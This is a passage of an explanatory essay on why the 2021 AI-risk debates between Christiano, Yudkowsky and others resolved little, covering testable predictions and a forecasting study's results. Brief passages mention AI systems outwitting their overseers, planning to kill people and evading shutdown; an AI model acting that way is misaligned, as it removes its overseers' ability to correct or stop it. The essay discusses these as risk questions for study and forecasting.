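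Tests of very different theories often share the bet's weakness. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with rival theories of consciousness designed a study together to test their competing predictions. It explains that in a pre-paradigmatic field, an experiment may test one theory directly while the others need extra assumptions to predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in the predictions. Researchers who insist on a test for which every theory has a prediction may end up with one that is peripheral to all of them. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both put a number on the olympiad, but it was peripheral to their dispute because neither had derived his number from his account of how AI might kill everyone.

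### What the participants thought of the dialogues

Ngo thought that his debate with Yudkowsky had run into their different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which were hard to pin down and even harder to resolve. He advised against more debate, since it would probably run into the same differences. He suggested that people instead try to think within Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive his conclusions themselves. They might then find new explanations of those conclusions, and clearer cruxes.

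Christiano mainly blamed communication style. He and Yudkowsky had different skills, tastes, and ideas about the standards a discussion should meet. He also saw a smaller difference in how they thought about the future, and felt that Yudkowsky was overselling his own approach.

Soares complained more specifically that almost none of the optimists ever described a complete hopeful future. He argued that people often think about the future in terms of separate properties and can lose track of which ones are incompatible. In his example, showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that any number is both. He asked Shah to choose one hopeful world he had thought about and describe it to Yudkowsky in great detail.

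Shah and a commenter called Vaniver then argued about whether this habit makes people too optimistic. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Shah replied that the same method can also give too low a figure. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the method predicts that an eighth are both, when a quarter are.

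His example from AI was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota. A standard training method with a few additions was enough for it to plan ahead, cope with hidden information and coordinate with teammates, although it had seemed improbable that one algorithm could do all three. So combining hopes as if they were independent makes people too optimistic if the hoped-for outcomes conflict, and too pessimistic if they tend to occur together.

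Shah agreed that people who search for a solution can also mistakenly treat related plans as independent. Suppose ten alignment plans all depend on the same fact, which has a 10% chance of being true. Someone who counts them as ten independent chances will think there is about a 65% chance that at least one works, but the real chance is at most 10%. Shah said he didn't reason this way. Vaniver still suspected that most people's tools for thinking about the future gave overly optimistic answers.

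Shah did share a scenario he had written a few years earlier, which mostly covered the period before AI could kill everyone. A reader objected that people in it might find out that an AI was planning to kill them and still have no way to fix it. Shah agreed that the scenario didn't address this.

Ngo pointed out that the complaint about vagueness applied to both sides. When Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast machine learning over the next decade, Yudkowsky seemed unable to be specific. Ngo added that other people's accounts look vague to someone who knows more than they do, but also to someone who is overconfident. Neither side could therefore use the other's vagueness to show that its model was better.

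The length of the record was also a problem. By LessWrong's count, the conversations were 198,846 words long, or about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Ben Pace, who was considering turning them into a short book, thought some of the long negotiation over bets wasn't worth reading.

### Examples and intuitions

In *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Issa Rice complained that the disputants gave few examples and relied on private intuitions. The only remedy Rice could think of was to learn many technical subjects and develop one's own intuitions. The page also includes David Manheim's suggestion that some of the disagreements may come only from people defining their terms differently.

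The 2021 debates added examples, but these did little to resolve the dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out that Steve Jobs could offer a successor at Apple almost any salary and still failed to find someone who matched him in important skills, such as judging a product's design. He argued that people are biologically very similar, so if gradual change produces many near-equals anywhere, it should produce them among people. He concluded that gradualism often sounds plausible and then fails. Christiano replied that the gradualism he used to predict AI wasn't about differences between people.

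The two sides also discussed startups. Yudkowsky's belief in undiscovered "secrets" suggests that a founder with a bold plan can sometimes get far ahead of everyone else. Holden Karnofsky, a participant in the debate, observed that Peter Thiel, who popularized the idea of secrets, had backed many companies with grand plans, and that these plans had generally not succeeded.

Soares noticed that each side had trouble using the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger couldn't apply gradualism without making bad predictions about Jobs, and Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the belief in secrets without making bad predictions about startups.

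More examples are useful only if people know which cases a model covers. People who have held a view for years know many unwritten exceptions to it, but outsiders know only the stated rule. If someone mentions an exception to their own model after hearing a counterexample, nobody else can tell whether it was always part of the model. It would have been more informative to give both men a list of cases and have each write down, before any discussion, which ones his view covered and what it predicted.

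### When two models agree until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions to bet on, perhaps partly because Yudkowsky's model is precise about some things and implies little about others. Vaniver compared this to the market for apples, where it is easy to predict that the number sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict the price. Yudkowsky was confident about general regularities, but many of the bets Christiano proposed, such as those on growth or revenue, were more like bets on the price.

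They may also expect people to see all the same things before a catastrophe. Christiano said in the closing discussion that when a safety method fails on stronger AI, it typically works until the AI can overpower or outsmart its overseers. Shah basically agreed, and Yudkowsky expects much the same. So all three think a method that will eventually fail could first produce years of good behavior.

An observation changes the relative odds of two models only if they gave it different probabilities. If both models give each year a 90% chance of passing without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, fifty years without a jump would leave their relative odds unchanged. If one gives 90% and the other 80%, each year without a jump multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.125. After ten such years, even odds become about 3.2 to 1, assuming the years are independent. So even a fairly small disagreement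 can be tested if people state it beforehand and wait.

Agreement until the end doesn't by itself make a view untestable. Two astronomers might predict the same sky every night until 2040, when one expects an eclipse and the other doesn't. Their disagreement can wait, because they have named the day and someone will be there to look. A prediction about AI is in the same position if it meets two conditions:

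- The person who makes it says what has to happen first, in terms that others can recognize when it happens.
- At least one of the possible results leaves people alive to see it.

If the first condition fails, the person can always say that AI isn't yet powerful enough for the prediction to apply. If the second fails, nobody will be able to learn the answer.

Yudkowsky's prediction about economic growth meets both conditions, because the four-year doubling he rules out would be evidence against him, and people would be alive to see it. They would be unlikely to survive events that confirmed his view. His broader claim that methods will fail once AI is strong enough is harder to test, because he hasn't said exactly how strong that is.

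People can sometimes test the reason for a prediction instead of waiting to see whether it comes true. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse under 100 tons can measure the strength of the steel instead of sending a 100-ton truck across. Yudkowsky's forecast relies on claims about what happens inside capable networks. Researchers can test some of these claims today, if both sides first agree on what each result would mean.

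### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran a more controlled attempt to resolve a related dispute. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and two experts on AI or related risks. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

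The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Their median answers were:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
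| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

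The participants also looked for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were not strong cruxes, although Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent much of their debate on such questions.

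The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An answer that changed one group's views would often have left the other's unchanged, as Lewis predicted when he argued that double cruxes are rare.

Another difficulty is that people who reason consistently can't expect new evidence to change their own estimate on average. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. They would raise their estimate to 30% if it did and lower it to 17.5% if it didn't, which averages out at 25%. A skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, thinks METR has a 5% chance of finding the abilities, and would move to 1% if it did. The concerned person should then expect METR's result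 to narrow the gap between them by about half a percentage point on average, while the skeptic should expect it to narrow by about seven. In this example, each expects the gap to narrow mainly because the other's estimate will change.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. However, a commenter on the results noticed an important omission in the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's view. It left out that group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

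The study would probably have put Christiano and Yudkowsky in the same group, since Christiano has put the risk of people losing control to AI at around 20%, which was the concerned group's final median. The skeptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, whereas Christiano and MIRI both make such arguments and disagree about their conclusions. The study is good evidence that weeks of serious discussion can leave a large disagreement almost unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about disagreements between people who share as many assumptions as Christiano and Yudkowsky do.

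In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had run an earlier, larger tournament on existential risks. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled. The institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, and that both had underestimated AI progress. So their records so far give no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

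Most of the collaboration's questions and some of the tournament's will resolve in 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it will then be able to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-term risks. Someone could still be right about AI in 2030 and wrong about it in 2100, particularly if the two models make the same predictions until near the end.

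### Whether anyone changed their mind

Few people abandon their theory, even after designing a study with a rival and collecting new data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in such adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of this last group had learned under what conditions each side's theory held. Christiano and MIRI never ran such a study, so they had less opportunity to learn this.

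The clearest effects of the maps were on readers. Opinion moved towards Yudkowsky's view in both the survey and the forecasts that followed the takeoff debate, and Zhu's FAQ helped one reader decide to work on Christiano's agenda. Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo changed Alexander's mind about tool AI, but Alexander read it in the debate itself, before writing his own map. Researchers on either side who say a map changed their conclusion are much harder to find.

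Shah came closest to describing what the conversations had done for a participant. He had hoped to find a new model of the problem that he could believe, which he thought would probably be worth more than the rest of a year's work. He didn't adopt Yudkowsky's model, which would have completely changed his research because it implies that the research is useless. He said he was bad at noticing when he changed his mind and couldn't easily give examples, but he was confident that he would now do significantly better at an Ideological Turing Test for Yudkowsky's view.

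He also estimated in the closing discussion that there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 20% chance of doom if it arrived then. If he had estimated both chances before the debates too, comparing the answers would have shown whether the debates had changed his views, even if he hadn't noticed.
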